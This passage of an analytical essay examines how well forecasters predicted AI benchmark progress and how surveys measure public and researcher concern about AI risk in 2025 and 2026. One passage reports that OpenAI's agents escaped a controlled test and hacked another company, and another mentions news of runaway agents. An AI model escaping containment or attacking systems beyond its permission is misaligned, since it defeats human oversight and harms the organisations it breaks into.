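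*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, well above either group's forecast. If the forecasters had a general habit of expecting gradual change, they would have underestimated progress here too. One possible reason for the difference is that hydrogen and carbon capture plants take years to finance and build, while a company can release a better language model as soon as it has trained one.

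Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put it at about the 3rd percentile. This comparison combines all the topics, so it can't show how accurate the educated public was on AI or whether it expected too little of the technology.

Simple computer rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend did better than the individual superforecasters and experts. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, and on these it is hard to do better than expecting things to go on as before. Someone who expected this on every question in the tournament would have finished ahead of most specialists overall, but would have been badly wrong about AI.

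Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was more than expertise did, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend. People's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction risk, so we can't tell from the record whose long-term fears are best founded.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 that were too slow

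Even after this experience, forecasters had not raised their estimates enough on several questions. In November and December 2025, LEAP's participants predicted the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert forecast.

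The test had only 15 problems, so the result depends on five correct answers. A 95% confidence interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. One reader of the institute's report noted that earlier models had already solved three of the problems, so only two of GPT-5.2's solutions were new. Counting only the best score of any model also favours high results, because each new model brings another chance of a lucky score. The experts' forecasts were too low, but perhaps by less than five years of progress.

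The question about METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year. If that horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach 8 hours around February 2027, and if it doubled every 3.6 months, by October 2026. The experts' median forecast was 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the closest of the three groups to these projections. METR has few tasks that long, so any confirmation will be rough.

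#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best example of how much depends on a forecast's exact wording. Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5, released as LEAP was getting under way, solved 29% of the main problems in a single run. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 50%. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had access to and 42% of those Epoch had held back. Weighted by the number of problems, that is about 50%, so AI reached the public's figure for 2030 more than four years early.

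In LEAP, 23% of experts and 6% of the public also expected AI to "saturate" the test, meaning that their median forecast for 2030 was a score of at least 90%. Someone whose median forecast was 75% may still have seen a decent chance of AI reaching 90%.

In September 2026, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, announced that Epoch had declared part of FrontierMath saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved its last unsolved problem. This does not mean that the 6% and the 23% were right four years early, because Epoch was referring to Tier 4, while LEAP's criterion concerns Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the lower tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The standards also differ, since AI systems had by then solved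 every Tier 4 problem at least once, whereas LEAP requires a score of at least 90%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on Tier 4. A model that does so well on the hardest problems would very probably exceed 90% on the easier ones, so the minority who expected saturation appear to have been right. This is an inference from one company's figure for a different set of problems. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has privileged access to part of it, although GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on that part and on the rest did not differ significantly.

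Many of the original problems also contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all problems, and that a preliminary review in May had flagged about a third as having fatal errors. If a third of the official answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%. A forecaster who knew this in 2025 would have been right to expect scores below 90% on the uncorrected test, however good she thought AI would become.

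### Forecasts that were too fast

These examples exaggerate how often forecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress, because when a forecast is for a distant date, only underestimates can be discovered early. If someone predicts that AI will reach a certain score in 2030 and it does so in 2026, the error is clear in 2026. If the true date is 2035, nobody will know the forecast was wrong until the end of 2030. Both kinds of error are equally visible on questions whose deadlines have passed, and forecasters expected too much progress on some of these.

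In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), users of a forecasting website also predicted the best score a year ahead. By February 2025 their median forecast was 65.7%, and they gave only a one in four chance to a score below 52%. GPT-5.4 Pro set its record of about 50% in 2026, after the deadline, so the best score at the deadline was lower. Only 15 people had taken part, and people who choose to answer a question like this probably follow AI closely. They overestimated progress, whereas LEAP's public underestimated it in forecasts on the same test a few months later.

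Leaders of AI companies have made bolder predictions. In December 2024, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 was still failing ten of the fifteen hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027", so his forecast runs to the end of 2027. Karger and colleagues note that he also suggested that year that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, which is harder to score because "could" is compatible with any outcome.

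LEAP's experts expect much slower progress than these leaders do. The leaders know about unreleased models, which may make them better informed, but they also raise money based on what AI might become. On tests with clear answers, the experts have so far tended to predict slower progress than actually occurred. Musk's claim covered everything a person can do, a far higher standard than a test score.

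AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to check because it describes events month by month. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers by about March 2027 and then accelerates research until superintelligence arrives later that year. In 2026, the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the predicted speed. At that rate, the superhuman programmer would arrive in early 2028, nearly three years after publication instead of 23 months. That is still about nine years before the public's median date for a much easier milestone, an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks four times out of five.

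## How worried the general public is

Most Americans are worried about AI, even though the public expects it to advance more slowly than experts do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by phone between 19 and 23 March 2026 about how concerned they were about AI. 38% answered "very concerned", 42% "somewhat concerned", and 18% either "not so concerned" or "not concerned at all".

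Polls like this one measure perceived risk, and a few also measure how high a priority people give it, but they contain little about how fast people expect change to come or what they do to prepare. If most people were complacent, we would expect far more than 18% to be unconcerned. But saying "somewhat concerned" doesn't commit anyone to doing anything, and the share of people who seem to fear AI varies enormously with the question.

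### Fear of human extinction

The lowest figures come from unprompted questions, in which people have to think of the risks themselves. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to "list three things" most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimates that 9% of the British public would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

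When YouGov gave British respondents a list of possible causes in 2023 and let them choose up to three, 17% chose AI or robots, about twice the share that named AI in the unprompted survey. YouGov's respondents chose about two causes each on average, while nearly all of those in the unprompted survey gave three. More answers per person should raise the share for every cause, and climate change did score much higher in the unprompted survey (58% against 38%). Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly. The second explanation resembles Yudkowsky's argument about the smoke-filled room, but the survey can't distinguish between the two.

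The figures are much higher when American pollsters ask directly about AI. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a poll of adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos from 9 to 13 October, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. About two-thirds saw a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September under the same title as its March release, reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially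 threaten human survival".

| What people said | Who and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named AI, unprompted, as one of the three likeliest causes of extinction | British adults, summer 2024 | 9% |
| Chose AI or robots from a list of causes | British adults, 2023 | 17% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | US registered voters, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 27% |
| There is a high risk of extinction due to AI | US adults, October 2026 | 33% |
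| There is a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Americans, September 2026 | About two-thirds |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | US adults, September 2026 | 73% |

These results come from different populations and years, but they don't necessarily conflict. A person could put the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century at 10% and still think climate change, nuclear war and pandemics are more dangerous. She wouldn't name AI among her top three causes or call extinction likely. But she may well call a 10% chance of everyone dying a high risk, and she would probably be at least somewhat concerned. She could therefore belong both to the 73% who are concerned and to the 91% who don't mention AI.

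For the same reason, "33% see a high risk" doesn't mean that the public puts the probability at 33%, or that a third of people think extinction is more likely than not. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and people treat that as an alarming warning. A respondent who ticks "high risk" could have a number lower than Hubinger's in mind, or no number at all.

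The answers also don't show when people expect the danger. The British survey specified the next 100 years, but someone concerned that "future AI systems" could threaten human survival might expect the danger in 2030 or in 2150. A person who expects AI to improve slowly for decades and then become uncontrollable can truthfully say she is very concerned. Her answer would count as evidence against general complacency, yet she might still be completely unprepared for rapid AI progress in 2027.

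### Good or bad for society

Answers to milder questions about AI's overall effect depend just as much on wording, especially on whether people can decline to take sides. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of the respondents were not sure about AI's effect or did not answer. Nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose either good or bad.

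| Poll | Question | Negative | Positive | Neither, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | More harm or good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Effect on society | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | About 1% |

About four in ten Americans seem to have a settled negative view of AI, and only about one in ten a settled positive one. Many of the rest apparently lean towards "good" when they have to choose. Between the Reuters/Ipsos and ABC polls, the negative share is 18 points higher and the positive share 31 points higher in the one without a middle option. The questions were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that headlines about a majority who think AI is bad depend partly on the lack of a middle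 option.

People with strong views on AI's effect on society are mostly negative. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Respondents split almost evenly on its effect on them personally, with 50% calling it good and 49% bad.

### What people fear most

Americans worry most about harms that already happen or that they can easily picture. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Fewer people, 33%, saw a high risk of extinction. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% of voters in an April Fox News poll said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps.

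Even after a summer of news about runaway agents, people feared the misuse of AI more than AI acting on its own. In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September (±2.5 points), although most respondents worried about both.

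AI ranks high among Americans' fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI "hurting the economy" came seventh. This ranking can't show that fear of AI has grown. Marketplace presented it as AI's first time in the top ten, but Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report on the survey, mentions that this was also the first year the survey included questions specifically about AI.

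The ranks are also imprecise because the shares are so close. Gazzetta reports that 51.9% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics, 51.8% of a loved one falling seriously ill and 49.7% of AI hurting the economy. With 1,221 respondents, the margin of error is at least 2.8 points, so chance could have put AI several places higher or lower. The survey does show that about half of American adults say they fear each of these effects of AI, roughly as many as fear serious illness in the family.

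As in the Federal Reserve banks' surveys, people are more pessimistic about the job market than about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans said AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, while 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) gives a higher figure, 53%, because its June question covered everyone in the household. If each earner in a two-earner couple independently had a 30% chance of being worried, at least one would be worried in 51% of couples. The two polls may therefore reflect about the same level of personal worry.

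### Did concern rise in 2026?

Concern grew between spring 2025 and spring 2026, but there is little sign that the events of summer 2026 increased it much further. The table lists only comparisons in which the same pollster repeated a question.

| Question and pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| The same | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
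| Fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Workers concerned about their own job (Quinnipiac) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Fewer US jobs within ten years (Gallup) | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

A change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll. If the margins are m₁ and m₂, the margin for the difference is

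√(m₁² + m₂²)

The Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If August's margin was the same, the margin for the change between the two polls is about 4.2 points. The measured 3-point rise could therefore reflect anything from a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise. The Straits Times correctly calls 39% the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but the rise since August may be sampling error.

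In Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, well outside any plausible margin of error. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by 4, so much of the increase may have come from people who had been undecided. Gallup's rise is smaller when measured from 2023, when 40% already thought AI did more harm than good. That share later fell and has now returned to its 2023 level.

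During the summer, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger of extinction, and leading AI companies called for a slowdown. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news of those calls. Yet Quinnipiac's measure of harm hardly changed between March and September, and the share expecting more good than harm was 34% in both months.

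The warnings may have had an effect that the polling didn't detect. Quinnipiac's repeated question is about people's day-to-day lives, which a break-in at a technology company doesn't affect. Its question about human survival would have been a better test, but the March release contains no equivalent. September's 73% isn't evidence of a fall from the 80% who were concerned about AI in March, because the two questions were about different things. The warnings may also have made already worried people more worried, which wouldn't change the number of worried people.

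Comparisons between pollsters are also unreliable. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll in May thought AI was moving too fast. The figure was 64% in a September survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Different panels and answer options could easily explain the drop, and the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that concern was growing. Dreksler and colleagues complained in 2025 that the field lacked high-quality studies that track the same attitudes over time, which would help show whether concern rose or fell in the summer of 2026.

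### Differences between groups

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and YouGov reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, which may have influenced his supporters, as his remarks on the coronavirus may have in 2020. Still, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 54% of Republicans held that view, as did 76% of Democrats. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

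Younger adults have turned against AI faster than older ones. According to Gallup, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Yet in Quinnipiac's March survey, the youngest generation was slightly less likely than baby boomers to be very concerned about AI (35% versus 39%).

The Quinnipiac University Poll offers some support for the idea that people are calm about AI because they know little about it. Half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Still, another 39% of the group that knew least were somewhat concerned. In the Chapman survey, however, people who used AI often were less likely to fear its effect on politics. Of those who used it at least weekly, 46% had this fear, compared with 55% of those who never used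 it. David Brancaccio of Marketplace could not tell from the data whether familiarity leads to trust or technology enthusiasts are simply optimists.

Nearly all this evidence is American. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, found that about 11% of Dutch respondents named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 7% of Americans. The Swedish survey described earlier found large groups of both optimists and people with mixed expectations. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than those in the United States and Britain, and that the Global South is badly under-represented in surveys. Claims that "the public" underestimates or fears AI are therefore usually based on a few rich countries.

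### Support for slowing AI down

Majorities want AI companies to slow down. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called slowing AI development a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing.

Support for a complete halt depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In an October 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. That is about twice the 30% who chose a halt in Quinnipiac's poll, which also offered a slowdown. Many people who accept a pause when asked about it alone probably prefer something milder. CBS News reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely.

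This caution predates the summer's incidents. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). When Reuters/Ipsos offered a similar choice in September 2026, 73% put safe development ahead of staying in the lead.

Yet in the CBS News survey, conducted in the same week as the Reuters/Ipsos one, most people said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Someone could want both this and a slowdown, for example if China agreed to slow down too. More probably, many people agree with each idea when they hear it and have never had to weigh one against the other. Respondents also don't have to live with the consequences of the policies they endorse in a poll. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent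 safety standards even if these slowed AI development, but they did not have to say what they would give up in return.

The belief that AI is developing too fast is a judgement about how fast it should develop. Someone could hold this belief while expecting only modest progress, and a person who expects rapid progress could welcome it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that AI "progresses fast on its own" but that the speed didn't really bother her, according to Boston 25 News.

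Quinnipiac's March survey comes closer to measuring expectations. In it, 51% said AI was moving faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. If people remember their expectations correctly, many more underestimated the speed than overestimated it. But some probably had no expectation before they were asked, and the question didn't cover what they expect next. People who were surprised by AI's speed may now expect it to keep accelerating, or may assume that the surprising part is over.

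### A low priority despite the worry

In The Argument's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% of voters who did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among all other voters, the share who named AI works out at between 5% and 6%. Given the rounding, these shares are practically the same, so believing that extinction is likely seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter considers AI a top issue.

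The title of Jain's article says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. Respondents could name only two issues, and someone worried about losing her job to AI may have answered "the economy". Others may have called extinction likely without thinking about what it would mean. Jain's own explanation is that the danger remains theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. He compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little indication of how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a leading issue.

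Asking people to rate an issue's importance gives very different results from asking them to rank it, because people who are rating issues can call all of them important. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey of 24–28 September (2,140 people, ±2.9 points) said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy.

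*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that over half of voters in the network's exit polls for the 3 November midterms described the data centres that run AI as a major factor in their vote. But when voters picked the most important issue from a list, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Such lists understate concern about anything they leave out, though the economy and democracy are broad enough to include several of people's worries about AI.

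People may oppose data centres for reasons other than the danger of AI. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community. When offered three possible reasons, 72% of these opponents agreed with electricity costs, 64% with water use and 41% with noise. The list did not include the danger of AI, so the answers don't show how many also had that in mind. But CBS News reports that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them.

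Even a voter who ranked AI first would have had trouble deciding whom to vote for. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

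## What educated respondents and specialists believe

People with more education or more knowledge of AI don't consistently see more danger in it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies with conflicting results. In one, people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT thought AI was riskier. In another, computer science students trusted AI more and saw less risk in it than the general public did. The Swedish survey likewise found more optimists among the better educated.

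"Educated people" is also too broad a category. A college graduate may know nothing about AI. An AI researcher may never have estimated the probability of a rare event, while a superforecaster does so regularly but may have no technical training. Most students have yet to specialise.

### Graduates, experts and superforecasters

During the XPT, the forecasting tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament's experts said 6% and its superforecasters 1%. The medians for extinction caused by AI were lower:

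| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Whether the graduates underestimated the risk depends on which of the other two groups was right. Their 2100 estimate is two-thirds of the AI experts' and more than five times the superforecasters'. Their 2030 estimate is a twentieth of the experts' and ten times the superforecasters'. All three groups expected almost all of the risk to come after 2030, but they answered before ChatGPT's release.

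Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument, with incentives for sharing the best arguments, hardly changed the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. Each group has a weakness as a standard for everyone else. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually worried about AI. The superforecasters had earned their title on questions that looked no more than about two years ahead.

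### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute then asked graduates from the same sample the extinction questions in a different form. It first gave them ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" | Ratio |
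|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. The first would justify an enormous effort to prevent extinction, and the second would justify spending less than most countries do on road safety.

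People who answer in whole percentages have to report any probability between 0% and 1% as one or the other. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 100,000 and writes 1% overstates it a thousandfold. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, note that people who answer 0% may feel invulnerable or may be rounding down. They tested finer answers between 0% and 1% in questions about swine flu.

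Errors at the bottom of a percentage scale are also mostly overestimates, which *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls an end-of-scale effect. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million can easily answer several percentage points too high, but at most a ten-thousandth of a point too low. The "1 in X" format lets people underestimate by a large factor too. Three extra zeros make the answer a thousand times smaller, and someone with no feel for the difference between a million and a billion may add them without much thought.

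The two formats also give different impressions of the same risk. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that people perceived a risk written as "1 in x" as about 30 points higher than the same risk written as a percentage. People answering in odds might therefore choose a smaller probability to express the same perceived risk. But the lowest risk tested was 0.1%, and the difference may already have been shrinking there, so this effect can hardly explain a 750,000-fold change. Some graduates may have misread the format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people sometimes think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is larger.

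The examples may have mattered more than the format. People who have just read the odds of a lightning strike or of a newborn becoming president will probably assume that extinction is also very unlikely, and the median answer was close to the 1 in 10 million given for a future president. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from its results how much each mattered. One reader suggested giving some people the very unlikely examples as percentages and others everyday examples as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

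The graduates' other answers cast doubt on whether either figure was a settled belief. Williams reports that their median year for human extinction was 2500. If the risk were the same every year, an even chance of extinction by 2500 would imply about an 11% chance by 2100, much closer to 5% than to 1 in 15 million. Yet their median estimate of the number of people still to be born was 9 billion, a total that would be reached around 2092 at the present rate of about 130 million births a year. Most of the graduates probably had a vague sense that extinction was possible and turned it into whatever kind of number the question asked for.

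An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters less because they had thought about these risks before or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the follow-up covered only the graduates. Even if the experts' answers shrank by a factor a thousand times smaller than the graduates' did, their 3% for AI would fall to about 0.005%.

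### Harvard undergraduates and a Harvard audience

Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 were less concerned about extinction from AI than American voters surveyed the year before. In the Harvard Undergraduate Association's survey of 273 students, about 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters with the same wording, 70% agreed. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite both results for comparison with their own survey. The 30-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but the two surveys may have used different recruitment methods.

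Their own survey took place at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

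About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after. Half worked outside academia, split almost evenly between scientific and other fields, and 15% were retired. Few were students, and only four were undergraduates, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether student opinion had changed since 2024.

For the main question, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who were very or completely confident in their answer rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and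 strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their estimate. Of the others, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers moved most:

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
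| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) Before the talk, familiarity made no significant difference to people's estimates. Afterwards, those who knew the arguments best tended to give lower estimates than newcomers, perhaps because the talk told them nothing new or because they knew better objections. The fall among self-described experts comes from just two people.

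Chance is a poor explanation for the overall rise. A split of 29 increases to 6 decreases is about 3,700 times more probable if each change had an 83% chance of being an increase than if both directions were equally likely. But there was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may have wanted to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, or may have reconsidered only because they were answering a second time. A second audience that heard a sceptic, or a talk on another subject, would have helped. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. Respondents rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when those who had just learned a lot might have rated it lower. The second survey came straight after the discussion, so it can't show whether the change lasted a week.

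The high starting point reflects the audience more than educated people in general. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered a nearly identical question, and their median was 5%. People who attend an evening talk with that title are likely to take its thesis seriously. Two features of the Harvard question could also have raised the figures. Its middle option was 40–60%, which an unsure person might choose. It also assumed that companies proceed unimpeded, which excludes futures in which governments intervene. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% without intervention and 10% with it, and that intervention is as likely as not, would answer 50% to this question and 30% to one without that assumption.

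### What AI researchers worry about most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably the largest such survey yet. The team wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflected researchers' opinions (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). One open question was "What worries you most about AI?", and Karanam sorted the 3,718 answers by hand (*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, less than hype about AI (5.1%). Another 1.4% said that nothing worried them, and 1.0% were worried that progress might slow down.

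The ranking depends partly on how the answers are grouped. Karanam counted the alignment and control of AI (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the three make up at most 8.4%, close to misinformation. But merging malicious use with misuse would have put that category even further ahead. One respondent who left out extinction had not just overlooked it, writing that they weren't worried about a rogue superintelligence at all, only about what people do with far stupider AI.

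The results of this survey and the AI Impacts survey are compatible, because researchers can take the danger of extinction seriously without it being their greatest worry. A question about their greatest worry shows only which worry ranks first, not how likely they think extinction is. In one imaginary group of 100 researchers, everybody gives extinction a 5% chance, considers serious harm from misinformation almost certain, and names misinformation as their greatest worry. In a second group of 100, three people give extinction a 90% chance and name it, while the other 97 give it one chance in a million. Extinction is the greatest worry of nobody in the first group and of 3% in the second. Yet the average probability of extinction is 5% in the first group and 2.7% in the second, and the median is 50,000 times higher in the first.

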